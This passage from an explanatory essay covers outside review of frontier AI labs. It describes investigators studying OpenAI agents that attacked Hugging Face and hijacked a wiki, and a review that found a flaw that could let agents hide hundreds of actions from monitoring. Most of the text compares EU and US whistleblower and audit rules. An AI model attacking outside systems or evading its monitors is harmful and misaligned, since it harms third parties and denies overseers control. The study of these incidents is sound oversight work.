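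The short visits also left the three researchers only six days to read over a thousand very long records, so they had AI models do most of the reading. They relied mainly on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was one of the models involved in the attack. It made mistakes and often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reading about. Wijk calls it "very credulous" in The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*, which also says that OpenAI dictated the terms.

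Before the investigation began, METR had proposed a more ambitious approach. The Decoder reports that METR wanted investigators to trace such behaviour to its causes in training and judge whether the developer's countermeasures would work, which it acknowledged could take weeks or months. Companies usually object that so much access would expose trade secrets. Heidy Khlaaf, who used to work at OpenAI and is now chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, replies that outsiders already get access to nuclear and aircraft systems, whose makers also care about their intellectual property. She is right that secrecy alone can't justify keeping everyone out, but nuclear and aviation inspectors have had decades to work out who may see what, while AI evaluators are still negotiating this case by case.

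OpenAI deserves some credit. The first visit was meant to be the only one, and the investigators had received only about 285 records, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. When they pointed out how incomplete these were, OpenAI invited them back twice and gave them most of the rest. But they apparently didn't have enough standing to add more questions.

#### More access, less publicity

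Some of the missing questions came up in a separate review. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood each sent a researcher to OpenAI to examine its system for monitoring agents. The review began before the incident investigation, so it wasn't a response to the August report. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* gives the review's terms, which differed from those of the incident investigation in almost every respect.

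| | Incident investigation | Monitoring review |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | What the agents did and why | OpenAI's system for watching its agents |
| Researchers | Three | Two |
| Access | Selected records, and conversations with researchers | Internal code, documents and some technical staff |
| What the public got | A 91-page report | A broad summary of a 61-page private report |
| Redactions | The investigators could say whether anything important was missing | The evaluators couldn't disclose what OpenAI had removed |

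With deeper access, the evaluators found several new weaknesses, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but they hadn't checked the fixes. If OpenAI's account is accurate, the findings reached people who could act on them and did, so the review worked as effective challenge even though hardly anyone outside could read the report. Confidentiality may even make engineers more willing to show their mistakes. But if OpenAI had done nothing, the public would have had no way of knowing.

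Publicity matters most when the company doesn't want to act. Engineers will usually welcome a report of a bug in their monitoring. If evaluators instead recommended that the company stop training its best model for three months, they would need either formal power to stop it or the freedom to tell someone who has that power.

OpenAI says it has since extended its monitoring and isolated models more strictly during tests. It also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra that September. METR later investigated similar incidents at Anthropic, and both companies promised to let outside evaluators work on their premises.

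In September, another incident became public, in which OpenAI's agents had hijacked a German wiki. Fortune (2026) reports that US Representative Pat Ryan said he and a colleague had written to OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack to ask whether it knew of any similar cases, and that the company had refused to answer.

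## What laws and company commitments require

OpenAI and the researchers who investigated its agents had to negotiate what the researchers could see, ask and publish. Legislators could set such terms for every company in advance. By December 2026, the European Union and three US states had adopted rules on warnings from staff or outside review at frontier developers, and the companies had made their own promises as well. Most of the rules require a company to write its own safety procedures and follow them, so their effect depends heavily on what the company writes.

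### The EU's Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act imposes extra duties on developers of the most advanced general-purpose models, which could cause society-wide harm ("systemic risk"). The Act states these duties in general terms, and the Code of Practice of July 2025 describes how to carry them out. The independent experts who led the drafting call the Code a voluntary tool in a statement reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*. Developers who don't sign the Code have to comply with the Act in some other way. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

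Under Measure 8.3 of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), signatories promise to promote a healthy risk culture. Of the instruments covered here, this comes closest to a rule against groupthink. The Code gives examples of such a culture rather than a list of duties. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, mentions leaders who set the tone, staff independent enough to assess risks without bias, and internal reporting channels that people use and managers respond to. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, adds that staff should be able to challenge decisions and should hear regularly about the whistleblower policy.

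These are sensible examples, but an outsider could hardly prove that a company had broken the promise. The easiest one to check is an anonymous survey asking staff whether they feel comfortable raising concerns. If 80% of a company's safety staff said yes one year and 55% the next, the board would know something had gone wrong, but the public might never find out, because the company wouldn't have to publish the figures.

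According to *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, an article on Kris Yotam's wiki, Appendix 3.5 of the code requires signatories to have independent external evaluators test their models. A company can skip this test if it shows, partly by comparing benchmark scores, that its model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies, or if it cannot appoint a qualified evaluator.

The first exception avoids pointless work when a developer makes a small change, but benchmarks only measure faults that somebody has thought of. The GPT-4o update of April 2025 would probably have looked about as safe as the previous version, because it did well on OpenAI's safety tests and none of them measured flattery. The second exception could become the norm if qualified evaluators stay scarce.

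CSET explains that developers are supposed to release a model only when all its systemic risks are at an acceptable level. An evaluator's bad result is therefore relevant to the deployment decision, which most of the US laws don't guarantee. But each company defines "acceptable" in its own safety framework, and its managers judge whether the model qualifies.

The Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for these models since 2 August 2026. Its powers include requesting information, accessing models and ordering recalls, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Unlike most testers, it can force a developer to recall a faulty model, but only if it learns of the fault. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models that were on the market before August 2025 have until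 August 2027 to comply. It is unconfirmed whether the Commission had used any of these powers against a frontier developer by December 2026.

### Whom the whistleblower rules protect

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), in force since January 2026, bars frontier developers from using any policy or contract to stop employees from disclosing a catastrophic risk or a violation of the law. Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025) explains that employees need only reasonable cause to believe there is such a risk or violation. They may report to the state attorney general, federal authorities, their superiors or authorized investigators.

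Confidentiality agreements like those at OpenAI in 2024 can therefore no longer keep these employees from approaching a regulator. But the signers of the 2024 letter wanted a right to warn the public, and SB 53 doesn't list journalists among the people an employee may tell. Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, still calls the law a step forward, because it protects internal reports and makes employers post a notice of employees' rights.

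The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) contains very similar rules, and its definitions are narrow. The rules cover only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of serious safety incidents. Apart from violations of the Act itself, the danger these employees report must be catastrophic, meaning that a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy more than $1 billion in property. It must also involve a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime by an unsupervised model, or a model that evades control.

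This definition would not have protected the testers who felt uneasy about GPT-4o, because flattery harms people one at a time and isn't on the list. OpenAI's policy on raising concerns is broader, because it covers the effects of the company's technology on society.

Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous internal channel. In Illinois, the company must give anyone who uses it monthly updates on the investigation and the company's response. Officers and directors must see the reports and responses at least quarterly, except for anyone accused in a report. This is a good remedy for structural secrecy because a warning can no longer stop at a middle manager, but the monthly and quarterly schedule makes it less useful for someone who objects to a launch planned for next week.

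The Illinois rules are also hard to enforce. The Act sets no fines for retaliation and gives employees no right to sue under it. Someone who lost a job for reporting a danger would have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law, which remains in force.

New York's RAISE Act has no such protection. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that legislators removed the original act's section protecting employees, including contractors, when they brought the law closer to California's. They also cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones.

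### Audits in Illinois and California

The first version of New York's RAISE Act required outside audits, and a policy working group in California recommended them, but MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that neither state's final law included them. Illinois put them in its law in 2026. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a shift from relying on developers' own documents to independent verification.

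From 2028, a frontier developer with annual revenue above $500 million must hire an outside auditor every year. The developer chooses and pays the auditor, but neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor is entitled to all materials reasonably necessary for the job, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. The developer can require the auditor to read these materials on the developer's premises and can restrict note-taking. Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

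An auditor with these rights would have a stronger position than the researchers who visited OpenAI in August 2026, since the company could not exclude a subject that the audit has to cover. But the audit covers compliance with the Act, which mostly means whether the company follows its own published framework. Suppose one company promises in its framework to delay any model that could help a beginner make a dangerous virus. If a test shows that a new model could do this and the company releases it anyway, the auditor will report a deviation and the attorney general can sue. If another company promises only that managers will take test results into account, it can release the model after its managers consider the same result and still pass the audit.

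One part of the Illinois audit goes further by requiring the auditor to assess the company's internal controls, including whether it has empowered the senior staff responsible for them. This resembles NIST's question about whether the person who receives a complaint can stop the system. A good auditor would ask which launches the head of safety had tried to delay and find out what happened to each one, rather than just check that somebody has the title.

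An annual audit mostly reviews decisions the company has already made. A model released the week after an audit could be in use for almost a year before the next one, so the auditor can't provide effective challenge to that launch. Fear of a bad report might still make managers more careful beforehand.

In September 2026 California adopted two laws about auditors, neither of which requires a developer to hire one. The first, SB 813 (text in GovBuddy's *SB 813*, 2026), requires a state agency to write criteria by 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations", which assess the risks of AI systems. A developer may pay such an organization at market rates, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the findings. The office of Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the law, calls the framework voluntary. Developers have a mild incentive to use it, because a court hearing a lawsuit over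 harm can consider an audit that followed an approved standard as evidence, although the audit doesn't settle the case.

The second law creates a public registry of AI auditors by 2029, after which only registered auditors may conduct audits for compliance with California law. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), auditors may not evaluate their own work, and anyone who helped run the audited system at the company within the past 12 months can't join the audit. The auditor gives the report to the company, and the law doesn't require the company to publish it. The auditor must note in the report where they lacked access or evidence, which is useful because there will at least be a record on file if the company withholds documents.

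An earlier version of AB 1405 would have barred auditors from taking a job with the company they audited for 12 months after the audit. The final law bars individuals from seeking or accepting such a job only while they are taking part in the audit. An auditor who hopes to work for a frontier developer could therefore audit it leniently and apply for a job as soon as the audit ends.

### The promises of September 2026

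In his 12 September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company. The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman then pledged that OpenAI would do the same.

Embedding evaluators in the company could solve problems that short visits and annual audits can't. An evaluator who is there every day can follow a launch decision while people are still making it, and can ask better questions the next day. But she may slowly come to see the company's habits as normal, as NASA's engineers did with O-ring damage. The company might reduce that danger by changing evaluators every six months, although each new one would need weeks to learn how things work. The bigger weakness is that embedding gives the evaluator access but doesn't by itself give her any say in the launch.

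On 29 September President Trump signed an accord with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. These measures would be worthwhile if the auditor could take a finding to board members who had not approved the project. NDTV Profit reported that Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it. It probably couldn't replace the Illinois audit, because Illinois lets companies follow a federal rule instead of its own only if that rule requires equivalent independent audits.

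Little of this was in operation by December 2026, though the EU's rules and SB 53 were in force. New York's law takes effect in January 2027, Illinois's audits start in 2028, and California has until 2028 for its criteria and 2029 for its registry. No evaluator is confirmed to have started work under the embedding pledges, and no auditor under the White House accord. OpenAI and Anthropic have shown that they will let outsiders in by hosting METR, but those visits were separate arrangements.

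### How the terms compare

SB 53 and the RAISE Act share a row in the table because they require identical frameworks and transparency reports, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*. Each report must state the extent to which outside evaluators were involved, but a developer that used none can simply report that.

| Instrument | Who picks the reviewer | Who pays | Guaranteed access | Are findings published? | Must anyone act on them? |
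|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | The developer | Usually the developer | Enough to do the evaluation | The Commission gets the results, and the public at most a summary | The developer should not release a model until it judges the risks acceptable |
| SB 53 and RAISE Act | The developer, if it wants one | The developer | None | A summary of the developer's own risk assessment | The developer must follow its own framework |
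| SB 813 and AB 1405 | The developer, if it wants one | The developer | None, but an AB 1405 report must list gaps | Not required | No |
| Illinois SB 315 | The developer | The developer | All materials reasonably necessary | Yes, with redactions | Recommendations don't bind the developer, but it can be fined for breaking its framework |
| Embedded evaluators | Depends on each company's arrangement | Depends on the arrangement | No legal guarantee | Depends on the arrangement | No |
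| White House accord | Depends on each company's arrangement | Depends on the arrangement | No legal guarantee | No legal requirement | No |

Every law that specifies who picks the reviewer leaves the choice to the developer. No reviewer in the table has a veto. The strongest outside power is the Commission's ability to order a recall, but the Commission is a regulator and doesn't review each launch.

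### Objections to the audits

Critics can argue that companies will comply without changing anything. Ren and colleagues interviewed red-teamers in China who described employers that did the minimum. The Illinois law could encourage the same behaviour, because a vague framework is easier to comply with than a precise one. The fines are also small. The smallest company that Illinois would audit has $500 million in annual revenue, or about $1.4 million a day, so the maximum fine for a first violation is less than one day's revenue and would do little to deter managers who knowingly accept a risk for gain.

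Supporters can reply that a framework has to cover certain subjects, including how the company uses outsiders and how it reviews test results before a launch. A company that weakens its framework must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days, so journalists and rivals can see what it dropped. Such publicity didn't stop Anthropic from giving up its pledge to pause, but it let people criticize the change. This argument is strongest for companies that care about their reputation. For the others, legislators would need to set some of the thresholds themselves or raise the fines.

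Auditors may go easy on the companies that hire them. This is a greater danger in AI than in ordinary accounting because there are so few clients. If three frontier developers pay an audit firm equally, losing one means losing a third of that income. Illinois bans fees that depend on the result, but an auditor may still want next year's contract. California can remove a registered auditor for misconduct, and its agency must write procedures for dropping verification organizations with conflicts of interest. Both measures work only if somebody notices the problem and reports it.

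A better remedy would be for the state to choose the auditor and collect the fee from the company. Illinois already charges large developers for administering its Act, so it could probably collect audit fees the same way. The state would then need officials who can tell a good auditor from a bad one, and would have to resist companies' lobbying over the choice.

Business groups also object that AI auditing barely exists as a profession. According to Citizen Portal's summary of a hearing on an earlier version of AB 1405, the California Chamber of Commerce called the bill "premature" because there were no objective standards for judging AI auditors, and warned that a registry without standards would lead to audits of uneven quality. The Business Software Alliance (2025), which represents software companies, also opposed the bill. The head of the Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group, replied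 that businesses couldn't work without audited financial statements and that registered auditors could create the same confidence in AI.

The comparison with accounting is only partly right. AI auditors have no equivalent of the detailed standards that financial auditing developed over decades, so they have no agreed way to decide whether a company's safeguards are good enough. But the shortage of auditors also results from weak demand, since few people will train for work that nobody has to buy. The Illinois law creates demand and gives firms until 2028 to prepare. California's agency can use the same period to write its criteria, and legislators have already moved the registry from 2027 to 2029.

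Strict independence rules will make the shortage of qualified auditors worse at first. Many of the people who best understand how a frontier developer trains and tests its models work for one now, or did until recently. For a year after they leave, AB 1405 bars them from auditing systems they worked on, which seems worth it to avoid the most obvious conflicts of interest. Illinois requires auditors to have demonstrated competence, including experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety, but the Act doesn't define how much competence is enough. A general accounting firm might try to qualify with a few consultants, who might miss problems the developer chose not to point out.
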